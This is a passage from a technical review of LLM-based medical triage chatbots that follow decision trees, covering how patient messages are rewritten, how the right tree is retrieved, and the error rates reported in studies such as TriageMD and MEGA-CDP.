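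*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) is the most direct test of turning patients' accounts into clinical prose, though it involves no search. A model retold each of 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinical voice, a voice that described the illness through money and work worries, and a voice that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinical voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% in the other two. Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking hardly helped. When the 11 models that could follow the procedure first rewrote the account as a clinical case, the accuracy gap between the clinical and patient voices fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patient voices rose by 3.9 points.

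Singh and colleagues also had the models fill in a form with fixed fields, such as onset and symptoms present. This closed the gap about as much as prose did, but accuracy was 7.1 points lower, partly because the form lost more of the patient's facts. The patient voices were synthetic and the models were small by current standards. Still, the result is good reason to think that clinical wording helps a model understand a patient, and it may well help a search too.

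*PACE-RAG* (2026) describes a comparison system that writes three versions of a query, searches with each and merges the results. This protects against an odd choice of words in one version, but not against a mistake that all three share. A tree-guided chatbot must still choose a single tree. If the versions lead to different trees, the message is ambiguous and the chatbot can ask the patient about it.

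**A hypothetical document.** In this method, known as HyDE, a model writes the kind of passage that would answer the question, and the program searches for real passages that resemble it. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested it on three sets of medical and biomedical questions in *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026). When Llama-3-8B answered the questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% with a plain search to 47.7% with HyDE, but it fell from 53.0% to 48.1% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.9% to 54.7% with Gemma-2-9B. The search method was the same for all three models, so answer accuracy is evidently a rough measure of search quality.

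One of their examples shows how the method can mislead a search. The question described a man with Parkinson's disease whose symptoms improved on an antiviral drug. The imagined passage covered Parkinson's disease and its usual treatment, and the search returned papers about drugs that cause similar symptoms. To address this, Kim and colleagues have the model also describe the most likely wrong answer, and they subtract each document's similarity to that description from its score. This beat the plain search with all three models, but the model could see the multiple-choice options when it wrote both descriptions, and a patient's question doesn't come with options.

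HyDE has a more basic problem in triage, because the model has to guess what is wrong before the program has asked any questions. If the model writes a passage about heart failure, the search will favour trees on that condition.

**A clarifying question.** *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) suggests that an AI clinician could ask the patient for clarification when it is uncertain, instead of guessing. This is the only option that gets new information from the patient, since the others rearrange what the patient has already said or add something from the model. The patient has to send another message, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer could change which tree the program picks. For most messages, a short rewrite by the model, containing only the complaints and their details, looks like the best starting point.

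### How a rewrite does harm

Suppose the model rewrites the patient's message like this:

> Patient with heart failure reports ankle swelling. Denies chest pain.

It reads like a competent clinical note, but it contains four of the five main kinds of rewriting error:

| Error | In the running example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedging | "No chest pain really" becomes "denies chest pain" | Question 2 of the tree looks settled |
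| Reversed negation (not in this rewrite) | "No chest pain really" becomes "reports chest pain" | The patient is sent to emergency care for a symptom nobody reported |
| Lost time | "Since last week" disappears | Question 1, on sudden onset, has less to go on |
| Added diagnosis | "Puffed" becomes "heart failure" | The search finds a treatment tree for heart failure |
| Dropped complaint | Breathlessness on the stairs disappears | The search misses the breathlessness tree |

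An added diagnosis or a dropped complaint changes the topic of the query, so the search can return the wrong tree. The other three errors may hardly affect the search, since similarity scores poorly reflect negation and time. But they cause mistakes later if the program reads the patient's answers from the rewrite.

**Lost hedging** has the clearest measurements. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 hospital documents to summarise for a clinician or rewrite for a patient. With an ordinary prompt, the models preserved the original degree of certainty for only 34–46% of the findings they kept. They turned 38–45% into definite statements, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". An explicit instruction to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was only 63%. The concern for triage is that a model will turn a patient's doubt into certainty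 in the same way, though the rates may differ for a two-line message because these documents were long and began in clinical language.

**Reversed negation** is harder to quantify. Du and colleagues' averages combine hedges with plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which make up about a third of their examples. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took general questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a word such as "not" or "never". The models changed their answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases. That test measured question answering in general. Singh and colleagues give a medical example, in which a patient with one form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of 11 models chose a different dementia, one known for visual hallucinations. When the same case was written with "no hallucinations" instead, eight of 11 chose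 correctly.

**Added diagnoses** can begin as reasonable translations. Seiffe and colleagues' students could translate "problems with passing water" as "dysuria", which turns the patient's rough description into a medical condition. The students flagged translations that came close to making a diagnosis. Jagga and colleagues' system went further when a pregnant woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her baby's lungs. The model recorded "breathing difficulty", as if she had the symptom herself, and the rules flagged an emergency.

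Models invent other details too. In Singh and colleagues' test, 34% of the rewrites of patient-voice accounts gave an age in numbers that the patient hadn't stated, and half of these ages were off by eight years or more. An invented vital sign, test result or dose appeared in 19% to 29% of rewrites, depending on the voice. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common. If the library has separate trees for children and adults, an invented age could lead the search to the wrong one. An invented denial could be taken as the patient's answer to a red-flag question that the chatbot hasn't asked.

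**Dropped complaints and lost timing** are harder to separate. Singh and colleagues' rewrites kept 96% of the facts in clinical accounts but only 84% and 81% of those in the patient voices, even though the prompt asked for every symptom and its timing. Their figures don't show how many of the lost facts were about timing. Aguiar and colleagues first had GPT-4o and Llama 3 turn their clinical cases into patient language, but gave up on this partly because the models sometimes left out important facts, such as the patient's sex. Newer models probably drop fewer facts, but they are still likely to drop the most from accounts that least resemble a textbook.

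### Safeguards

The program should store the patient's original words beside every rewrite. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the original visible to the clinician and warn against letting a rewrite replace it in a medical record. The program can also search with both versions. If they lead to different trees, that is a reason to ask a question before choosing one.

A second rule is to use the rewrite only for the search. When the program reaches question 2 of the breathlessness tree, it should look for the answer in the patient's words, "no chest pain really", rather than in the model's rewrite, "denies chest pain". MedDM instead puts the rewrite, D′, into the prompt for the next reply along with the retrieved tree, so an error in the rewrite can become an answer at a node.

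This rule has a drawback, because Singh and colleagues' models performed better on clinical prose than on patients' own accounts. But their task was to diagnose a whole case, while a node requires only one fact. If the patient's words don't settle that fact, the program can ask the patient, which would be safer than relying on a rewritten message.

A separate check can compare the message with the rewrite before the search, and it has to look for both missing and added facts. When Singh and colleagues created their patient voices, a second model checked that each retelling contained every original fact, and the system regenerated those that failed. Three physicians who reviewed 300 of the retellings found no missing or altered facts. But the check did not cover additions, and other models found at least one that was clinically relevant in 79–94% of the patient-voice retellings.

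Ordinary code can catch some additions by rejecting any rewrite that contains a number, drug name or disease name with no counterpart in the message. Checking whether the rewrite keeps the patient's hedging needs a model, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that it is worth asking about hedging in a separate question. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time when they asked it directly how certain a phrase was, but when it summarised documents with an ordinary prompt, it preserved the level for less than half of the findings it kept. Their scale has a level for "certainly absent" but none for "probably absent", which a triage checker would need for phrases like "no chest pain really".

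Finally, the chatbot can read back what it understood: "You get out of breath on the stairs and your ankles have been a bit swollen since last week. You don't think you have chest pain, but you're not certain. Is that right?" This can catch errors that comparing texts would not reveal, such as taking "puffed" to mean "out of breath" when the patient meant "bloated". The summary has to use everyday words, because a patient can't reliably confirm "exertional dyspnoea". It should also keep the doubt about chest pain, since a patient in a hurry may agree to a neat summary that is slightly wrong.

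### Dialect, second languages and speech

Noora Health's messages come in seven languages, usually typed in Roman letters instead of the language's own script, and people often mix languages within a phrase, as in "chest mein dard" for chest pain. Jagga and colleagues' system therefore translates every message into English before rewriting it, and a "no" or a "maybe" can be lost in translation too. The share of emergencies the system caught ranged from 73% in Punjabi to 87% in Telugu, and was 77% in English. Each language had only 40 to 127 test messages, so these differences may be due to chance.

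The script a patient writes in can affect a model's accuracy. Jagga and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khullar and colleagues in which Roman spelling lowered F1 scores on real maternal-health messages by up to 24 points, even when the model had correctly inferred what the patient meant. Ordinary spelling mistakes may matter less. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* cites a medical language model that still identified the right concepts after researchers replaced random letters in the terms.

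There is less evidence on dialect. Singh and colleagues used voices that differ in much more than dialect, and they caution that these voices don't represent how any real community speaks. A developer can't infer from their results how a chatbot will handle messages from a Glaswegian or someone writing in a second language, and would have to test it with messages from such patients.

Noora Health's patients and Sun and colleagues' forum users typed their questions. A voice service can introduce errors before the rewriting begins. If the speech-recognition software misses the "no" in "no chest pain really", the rewrite can match the transcript and still be wrong. Comparing the two texts won't reveal the mistake, so the program has to keep the recording or read the summary back to the patient.

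## Finding the right tree

The program then uses the query to search the library. In the running example, the trees for breathlessness and swollen ankles both fit the message, and a tiny difference in their scores can determine which comes first.

### Ranking the trees

The program compares the patient's message with a description of each tree. TriageMD's descriptions are short. The headache chart, for example, covers "mild to severe pain in the head", at all ages and in both sexes. The score for each tree is the cosine similarity between the message's embedding, *q*, and the tree's embedding, *t*:

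cos(*q*, *t*) = (*q* · *t*) / (|*q*| × |*t*|)

To get *q* · *t*, the program multiplies each number in *q* by the number in the same position in *t* and adds up the products. |*q*| and |*t*| are the embeddings' lengths, each the square root of the sum of that embedding's squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the angle between the embeddings. Two embeddings at right angles score 0.

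Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a simple meaning. For illustration, suppose there are only two, one for how much a text concerns breathing and one for how much it concerns swelling:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the message |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | (3, 4) | |
| Swollen-ankles tree | (5, 12) | (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13) = 63/65 ≈ 0.969 |
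| Breathlessness tree | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.960 |

The swollen-ankles tree scores higher by less than 0.01. If the patient had written slightly more about the stairs, making the message's embedding (4, 4), the breathlessness tree would score higher, at 0.99 to 0.92. The scores measure only how well the topics match, so they don't reflect that breathlessness is the more dangerous symptom.

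A second step can correct this. TriageMD passes the ten closest charts and their scores to a language model, which picks one. Janiszewski and colleagues do the same with their 314 nurse guidelines, which are too many to fit in one prompt. Their model sees each candidate's title, definition and body system, and the program lets it answer only with a title from the shortlist. If candidates tie, the model is instructed to prefer the guideline for the more specific part of the body and to give precedence to a life-threatening condition. In the running example, the rule about life-threatening conditions would favour the breathlessness tree.

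### How often TriageMD finds the right chart

Liu and colleagues tested the search on invented patients. Four language models each wrote 20 opening statements for every one of the 100 charts, ten of them with at most 25 words and ten with at least 50. That made 2,000 statements per model and 8,000 in all, each with an age and a sex. The system scored a point when it returned the chart that the statement's writer had started from. The preprint gives these results for choosing with the language model alone (GPT-4o-mini), with similarity alone, and with the two combined:

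| Model that wrote the statements | Language model alone | Similarity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.70% | 86.60% | 90.60% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.75% | 89.75% | 88.25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 72.40% | 76.65% | 79.60% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 72.75% | 75.55% | 80.20% |
| Average | 78.40% | 82.14% | 84.66% |

The combination did best on average, but it beat plain similarity by only 2.5 points. On Claude 3 Haiku's statements, the language model made the results worse because it overruled the search more often when the search was right than when it was wrong.

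Accuracy depended more on which model wrote the patient statements than on the method. Combined accuracy ranged from about 80% to 91% across the writing models, with the same charts, search and model choosing the chart. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini and DeepSeek wrote more generic statements, which matched more charts. If so, a clinic whose patients write vaguely should expect accuracy near the bottom of this range or below it.

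The similarity search put the right chart in its top three for 95.29% of statements and in its top five for 97.71%. The language model was given the top ten, so the right chart was missing at most 2.29% of the time. But the model chose wrongly 15.34% of the time, so the right chart was on the list in at least 85% of its errors. A better embedding model would therefore fix few of the errors. A stronger language model might fix more, because the one used, GPT-4o-mini, was small and cheap even in 2025, but no model can recover information that the patient left out.

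These figures may be too high for real patients, who have never seen the charts' descriptions. The models that wrote the statements worked from each chart's name and description, and the search compares the statements with those same descriptions.

In other respects the figures may be too low, because errors in the answer key would keep even a perfect system below 100%. One statement described loose, watery stools and frequent trips to the bathroom. The system chose "Diarrhea", which seems reasonable, but lost a point because the official chart was "Abnormal Looking Stools". Another statement, in which a child says her tummy hurts, is labeled "Chest Pain".

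### Which charts it confuses

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups. One group, overlapping symptoms, accounted for 36.5% to 50% of errors, depending on the writer. For instance, people often mention chest pain and shortness of breath together, but each has its own chart. A teenager whose periods were "really painful and heavy" got the chart for heavy periods instead of the one for painful periods. Kim and colleagues note that search models trained on biomedical literature don't directly address this problem, because distinct conditions can still look alike.

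Age or sex caused nearly as many errors, from 31.4% to 46.3%. TriageMD adds both to its search query, which pulls the result towards charts for a particular group. It retrieved "Limping In Children" for a five-year-old boy with a sore shoulder, and "Confusion In Older People" for a 75-year-old man who didn't feel quite right but hadn't mentioned confusion.

In the remaining errors, a distracting detail in the opening led the system to the wrong chart. A 12-year-old girl reported a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, and the system chose the anxiety chart instead of the chest-pain chart. The accuracy score counts this error the same as the mix-up over periods, but the possible harm is very different. A more useful test would follow both charts to the end and count how often the wrong one gives less urgent advice.

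### How this compares with searching for passages

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, a Yale-led study, is the most detailed evaluation of ordinary medical RAG, with 80,502 annotations by 18 medical experts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of medical exams. They answered each question once unaided and once with 16 retrieved passages from sources such as PubMed, Wikipedia, guidelines and textbooks.

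Only 22% of the retrieved passages supported anything that a good answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. Retrieval worked somewhat better for the patients' questions than for the exam questions, but the top-ranked passage was still irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions. TriageMD's top-ranked chart was right for 82% of statements. Much of this gap arises because TriageMD has only 100 charts to search, while PubMed alone supplied 23.9 million articles. Still, a small library is an advantage of the tree-guided design, and the library's owners can read every item in it.

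The models also made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages, and Llama cited just over a quarter. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's share fell by one percentage point. When someone asked whether poison ivy spreads between people, the search returned material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described the character in its answer.

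Adding a filter to remove irrelevant passages and a second search that used the model's first answer as the query raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one difficult set of exam questions and 8.2 on another. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same sets but nothing on three easier ones. The filter needed training on the experts' labels. The trained filter recognised 66% of the relevant passages, while GPT-4o without such training recognised only 32%.

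Both models are now old, but later results are also mixed. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found small and inconsistent gains across five open-weight models. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its library held a relevant passage for 96.5% of queries, but adding passages slightly lowered the quality of answers. The loss grew with the size of the model, probably because a large model can already answer without the passage, and the passage interferes. By contrast, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports clear gains on medical licensing questions when the system reformulated the query and a second model re-ranked the results. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), a retrospective study, also found that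 retrieval made models more accurate.

Janiszewski and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison for decision trees. GPT-5.2 recommended the right level of care for 47% of 566 written cases on its own and 50% with web search. Accuracy rose to 90% when the system selected a nurse guideline and put the full text in the prompt. The test heavily favours the guidelines, because their publisher wrote each case to test one question in one guideline. Still, the result suggests that retrieval helps a great deal when the task is to follow a particular standard and the search finds the document that sets it.

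Retrieving an irrelevant passage does less harm than retrieving the wrong tree. In the Yale-led evaluation, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were true, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. The model could fall back on its training, which a program that follows a tree is built to prevent.

### Searching once or at every turn

TriageMD searches once and keeps the chart it selects, unless that chart links to another. MedDM searches again at every turn, using the whole dialogue, which could correct a wrong first choice. If the patient in the running example mentions the stairs again, the breathlessness tree may rank above the one for swollen ankles.

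The repeated searches aren't independent, because the dialogue fills up with the current tree's questions. After questions from the swollen-ankles tree about calves, veins and long journeys, most of the text is about legs, even if the patient answered "no" every time. The next search can then return the same tree because of its own questions. When two trees score as closely as 0.969 and 0.960, a small change in the rewrite could also make the chatbot switch back and forth between them, asking the patient questions from both in no sensible order. Li and colleagues describe the repeated search but did not measure whether it corrects more wrong choices than it introduces.

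A compromise would be to search once and repeat the search only when the patient brings up something new. The repeat search should use the patient's statements without the chatbot's questions, and the program should change trees only if the new one is a clearly better match.

### Showing the patient the top three

Liu and colleagues propose showing patients the recommended chart along with the three closest matches. The right chart is among those three 95.29% of the time, but the patient still has to recognise it. To match the program's accuracy of 84.66%, patients would have to pick the right chart in about 89% of the cases where it appears (84.66 / 95.29). Liu and colleagues did not test how often patients pick the right chart.

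Whether patients could pick the right chart themselves probably depends on the charts. Most people can say whether their periods are more painful or more heavy, but few could choose between "Raised Spots And Lumps" and "Swellings Under The Skin", which the system confused. The choice is most dangerous when patients are wrong about what is causing their symptoms. For example, the girl with the strange feeling in her chest might well have picked the anxiety chart.

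Asking about symptoms seems better than showing chart titles. If the top two trees are for breathlessness and swollen ankles, the chatbot can ask, "Which is bothering you more, your breathing or your ankles?" But a patient may be more bothered by the less dangerous symptom, so the answer should decide between trees only when they are similarly urgent.

### Filtering by age and sex

A program can use age and sex to remove every tree that can't apply to the patient before it compares any scores. Janiszewski and colleagues' system does this, but it accepts only an age or sex that the note states explicitly. If the note gives neither, the system keeps all the guidelines.

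A filter would stop an adult from getting a chart for infants, but it wouldn't have prevented the errors in TriageMD's test above. "Limping In Children" applies to a five-year-old, and "Confusion In Older People" applies to a man of 75. These charts ranked first because the query included the patient's age. A designer could therefore filter by age and sex and then leave them out of the query, so that the shoulder pain is compared only with descriptions of symptoms. Nobody appears to have tested this on TriageMD's statements, although it would be easy to do.

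The filter also makes wrong data more harmful, because a wrong age there removes the right tree instead of just shifting the scores, as it would in the search text. The program should ask the patient directly for their age and sex and never take them from a model's rewrite, which may contain an invented age. Age limits also need some tolerance. TriageMD's chart for coughing in children covers ages 2 to 12, but it still suits a child who turned 13 last week. For trees about pregnancy or particular organs, asking whether the patient could be pregnant or has the organ is safer than inferring it from the recorded sex.

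### When no tree fits

A search by highest similarity always returns a tree, even when none fits the patient. If a chatbot's library contained only the two trees in the worked example, someone with a toothache would still get one of them. MedDM's retrieval formula has this problem, and its library has large gaps. Of its 1,202 trees, only three come from dermatology and 20 from psychiatry, so a patient with an unusual rash may well get a tree from another department.

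The model that chooses a flowchart in TriageMD can return "no flowchart available". Janiszewski and colleagues also allow "none", but only if nothing in the collection is clinically relevant. A simpler method is to reject trees below a minimum similarity score, although the right minimum may differ between short and long messages.

Every statement in TriageMD's test had a matching chart, so the test could not show whether the system would return a chart when none matched. It did show that the system sometimes found no chart when it should have found one. In one case, a 75-year-old man wrote that he coughed a lot after eating and thought he was "aspirating" his food (breathing it in). The system returned no chart, although the one for difficulty swallowing was among the five closest. He would at least have been told to seek medical attention.

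Choosing a chart when none fits is the more dangerous mistake, and its rate is unknown. Developers could measure it by removing one chart at a time from the library and searching again with the statements written for that chart. For each statement, the system should return either "no flowchart available" or another chart that a clinician accepts as suitable.

A catch-all tree doesn't solve the problem of a missing tree, because it lacks the specific questions that the missing tree would have contained. The American Medical Association's book has a catch-all tree, "Feeling Generally Ill", for a vague sense of being unwell. It was a frequent source of confusion in TriageMD's test, and was the correct chart in several of the published examples of errors. When no tree is suitable, the chatbot should therefore ask a few general red-flag questions and then refer the patient to a person, with a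 deadline that depends on the answers. If it only says "Seek medical attention", the patient has to judge how urgent the problem is.

### Two complaints

Janiszewski and colleagues' system extracts one primary reason for the contact and a list of secondary ones. The primary reason is normally the first complaint in the note, unless another finding is clearly more urgent. The system chooses a guideline for the primary reason and uses the secondary reasons as background when answering the guideline's questions.

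This works if the chosen tree includes a question about the other complaint. In the running example, the breathlessness tree has a question about swollen ankles, so it covers everything the patient mentioned. If the swollen-ankles tree has no question about breathing, it covers only one of the two complaints. A program could then settle the choice, which the similarity scores could not, by listing the patient's complaints and preferring the tree whose questions cover the most of them.

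Unrelated complaints need separate trees, because a breathlessness tree won't include questions about a mole that has changed colour. The program can put the red-flag questions from both trees first, ask any shared question only once, and give the more urgent result. With two trees, patients have to answer more questions, and more of them will get advice that is too urgent. If each tree over-triages one patient in ten and the errors are independent, following both could over-triage nearly one in five (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). The program should therefore run a second tree when the patient has a complaint that the first leaves out, not just because the two trees' scores were close.

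### Why a wrong tree goes unnoticed

Suppose the program follows the swollen-ankles tree. In this invented tree, the first question is whether one calf is painful, and the patient says no. The second is whether the patient has been standing a lot. The patient, who works in a shop, says yes, and the tree ends with advice to rest with the feet up. The program interpreted both answers and followed the tree correctly, but it never asked about breathing. The right tree would have led to advice to see a doctor within a day, or to call an ambulance if the doubtful chest pain turned out to be real.

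Nothing in that conversation looks like an error. Each question makes sense after the last, and the patient can't see which questions are missing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TriageMD has no way to detect or recover from a wrong chart. One of its safeguards may even hide the problem. If a reply isn't relevant to the current question, the system politely acknowledges it and repeats the question. A patient who answers a question about calves with "it's really my breathing that worries me" could get this response, although that reply is the best evidence available that the chart is wrong.

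A language model may not notice this even if it reads the whole conversation. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations between triage nurses and patients, and asked for an urgency rating from 1 to 5 at five points. The ratings were no better at the end than after the first four turns, which contain the main complaint. Removing those four turns changed the ratings at every later point, while removing turns from the middle made almost no difference.

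When asked, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 could both list red flags from the later turns, so the models had not simply missed that information. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct rating became less likely as the conversation went on. In another test, models and clinicians could wait for more information before giving a rating. The clinicians waited longer and agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings, scoring at least 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best model scored 0.295.

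Srirag and colleagues tested how models rate urgency, not how they choose a tree, and the models had no tree to follow. Models may do better on a narrow question such as "Does this tree still fit?" But developers shouldn't assume that a model will reconsider the opening complaint just because the prompt contains evidence against it.

### Catching the mistake

Some trees can correct a wrong choice of tree. TriageMD's charts include nodes that send the patient to another chart, and some questions in the nurse guidelines link to a more appropriate guideline. When the first question answered "yes" has such a link, Janiszewski and colleagues' system switches to the linked guideline and starts on its questions. It allows up to five switches and keeps a list of visited guidelines to prevent loops. These links work only if the guideline's writers foresaw the confusion and the wrong tree happens to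 include the question that reveals it.

Other warning signs can appear before the tree's first question. The top two search scores may be nearly equal, the language model may pick a different tree from the one the search ranked first, or the tree may leave out one of the patient's complaints. Any of these is a good reason to ask the patient a question before starting the tree. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the system's confidence and involving a clinician, but leave both to future work.

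During the conversation, the program can count replies that don't fit the question. One may be small talk, but two that mention the same new symptom should trigger another search. An unbroken run of "no" answers is another warning. Janiszewski and colleagues' system reached the end of a guideline without a single "yes" in only nine of its 566 cases. On 43 outside vignettes, it gave the right level of care 41% of the time, and more than half of its errors came after nothing but "no" answers. Clinical experts thought those vignettes had too little detail to judge without asking the patient more, so the cause was probably missing information, not a wrong guideline. In either case, the program shouldn't treat a run of "no" answers as reassuring, as the invented breathlessness tree does when four of them lead to a routine appointment. Many errors also occur without this warning. On a second outside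 set, where accuracy was 58%, most of the errors were definite recommendations for the wrong level of care.

A chatbot could also check its choice of tree before giving advice. It would guess the main complaint from the conversation without the opening turns, search with that guess, and see whether the same tree comes first. Srirag and colleagues had models make this kind of guess, and even the weakest model's guesses were fairly close to the original complaint. Because the model doesn't see the opening turns, it can't anchor on them. The check is still biased towards the current tree, whose questions shaped the rest of the conversation, so a different result is more informative than a matching one.

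The patient can also help at the end. Before giving the advice, the chatbot can say, "These questions were about your swollen ankles. Is anything else bothering you, such as your breathing?" This adds one message and mentions the complaint that the tree left out. But the end of the conversation is too late to catch the most dangerous mistakes. Asking every patient about severe breathlessness, chest pain and a few other red flags before choosing any tree would catch some emergencies even if the search then returns the wrong tree.

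## Who chooses the next question: the model or a program

Once the search has returned the breathlessness tree, the chatbot has to decide what to ask first, recognise when the patient has answered, and stop at the right leaf. A designer can leave these decisions to the language model, use ordinary code to move between nodes, or let the model move through the tree by calling a tool. When the conversation goes well, the patient may not notice which design is in use.

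### Three ways to run the same tree

In the simplest arrangement, the model's prompt contains the whole tree and an instruction to follow it. In the running example, the model should first ask whether the breathlessness came on suddenly, but nothing forces it to. Because the prompt includes question 3, on swollen ankles, and the patient has already mentioned them, the model may go straight to "see a doctor within a day" without ruling out either emergency. It may also ask something that isn't in the tree, such as whether the patient smokes. If the model departs from the tree in either way, the designer can only reword the prompt or choose a better model.

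A controller is a program that chooses the next question for the model. It starts at question 1, which is whether the breathlessness came on suddenly, and asks the model only to judge whether the patient's first message answers it. The message doesn't, so the controller has the model word the question for the patient. If the patient replies that it crept up over a few days, the model reports a "no" and the controller moves to question 2. The model doesn't need to see the rest of the tree, so it can't jump ahead. CPGPrompt and TriageMD both work roughly like this.

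A third arrangement gives the model a tool. *FloCA* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a flowchart in a program with four functions. One returns the text of a node, and another lists the answers that lead out of it. A third takes a node and one of those answers and returns the next node, and the last checks whether a node is an end point. In the running example, the model would request question 1 and get back its text and two allowed answers, yes and no. It could choose one of them, or stay at question 1 and ask the patient. If it chose "no", the tool would return question 2. The model could repeat these steps before replying to the patient, so if the opening message answers several questions, the chatbot can move past all of those questions in one turn.

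The tool is much like a controller, since code stores the tree and allows only the moves it contains. They differ mainly in whether the program or the model starts each step. A controller calls the model when it needs to interpret an answer, whereas a model with a tool may be free to decide when to call it. A model with that freedom could write to the patient without calling the tool, so the program should block any message that doesn't come from the current node.

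*DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses looser control, fixing only the stages of the conversation: symptoms, then medical history, then a graph of likely causes. Within each stage, the model chooses questions using confidence scores. On two sets of Chinese consultations, this raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 5.18% over prompted models such as GPT-4o. This approach may suit diagnosis, but it can't ensure that the chatbot asks a particular red-flag question.

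### What a controller guarantees

A correctly coded controller guarantees that the chatbot asks the tree's questions in an order the tree allows and recommends the leaf that the recorded answers lead to. The same recorded answers always lead to the same leaf, so someone investigating a complaint can replay the conversation and find the node where it went wrong.

The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the system:

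| What can still go wrong | In the running example |
|---|---|
| The search chose the wrong tree | The controller works through the swollen-ankles tree in perfect order |
| The tree contains an error | Someone swapped the branches of question 2, so patients with chest pain go on to question 3 |
| The model misreads an answer | "No chest pain really" becomes a plain "no" |
| The model changes the meaning when it words a message | "Did it come on suddenly?" becomes "Is this new?" |
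| The tree doesn't fit the patient | The patient has had lung disease for years and always gets out of breath on the stairs |

The wording error weakens even the guarantee about questions, because the log will show that the controller asked question 1 although the patient answered a different one.

These errors add up even if the controller always follows the chart correctly. TriageMD found the right chart for 84.66% of opening statements. If we assume that the model then reads each of three answers correctly 98% of the time and that errors are independent, about 80% of patients get through the right chart without a mistake (0.8466 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.80). Some of the others will still get suitable advice by luck.

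### How much worse models do when they have to ask

The main evidence against letting the model choose the questions comes from MEGA-CDP, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from 2,274 guidelines. They tested 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines. The model always received the text of the right guideline but had to work out the tree from it.

Each model did every case twice. In one version, it read a full description of the patient, then wrote out its steps and its decision. In the other, it had the guideline but had to get the patient's details by asking a simulated patient one question at a time, with answers drawn from the case description. The average share of correct decisions was 40.51 percentage points lower in the second version, at about 25% compared with 65%.

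| Model | Correct with the full case | Correct when it had to ask | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.38% | 45.40% | 99.22% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.81% | 26.64% | 95.44% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 66.69% | 35.10% | 98.87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.14% | 28.73% | 78.17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.06% | 23.73% | 74.77% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (medical) | 57.56% | 4.07% | 24.05% |

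Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when the models had to ask the questions, but it was still wrong in more than half of the cases. Some models lost points because they broke the required format or never finished the dialogue, but that explains only part of the drop. If every unfinished GPT-5.4 dialogue counted as wrong, the model was right in only about 32% of those it finished (23.73 / 74.77). Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished almost all of its dialogues and still lost 30 points.

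The test may be somewhat harsh on the models. Chen and colleagues wrote each case from a single path through a tree, so the simulated patient may have had little to say when a model asked a sensible question about something else, even if a real patient could have answered it. In other ways the test may be easier than practice, because real patients also give vague answers and the models didn't have to choose the guideline.

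### Measuring how far a model strays from the path

A model can reach the right decision after asking the wrong questions, so Chen and colleagues also scored the path. A judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares each of the model's steps with each step in the reference path and gives the pair a score from 0 to 1 for how well they match. The distance between two steps is 1 minus that score. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then pairs up the steps of the two paths from start to finish. It never goes backwards, but it can pair one step with several. It chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance, and the pathway cost is the average distance per pair:

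pathway cost = (sum of the distances) / (number of pairs)

In the breathlessness tree, the path to "see a doctor within a day" has three questions: sudden onset, chest pain and swollen ankles. Suppose a model asks only about chest pain and swollen ankles, and suppose matching questions have a distance of 0 and all others a distance of 1. The algorithm has to pair the two first questions, sudden onset and chest pain, at a distance of 1. It then pairs chest pain with chest pain and ankles with ankles, both at 0. The total is 1 over three pairs, so the cost is 33%. Other mistakes have different costs:

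| What the model asks | Distances in the best pairing | Pathway cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden onset, chest pain, ankles | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
| Sudden onset, smoking, chest pain, ankles | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 25% |
| Chest pain, ankles | 1, 0, 0 | 33% |
| Ankles, chest pain, sudden onset | 1, 0, 1 | 67% |

The last model gets all three facts but has the highest cost because it asks for them in reverse order. The cost also does not reflect how dangerous a mistake is. Leaving out the question about sudden onset could be fatal, but it raises the cost only a little more than asking an unnecessary question about smoking.

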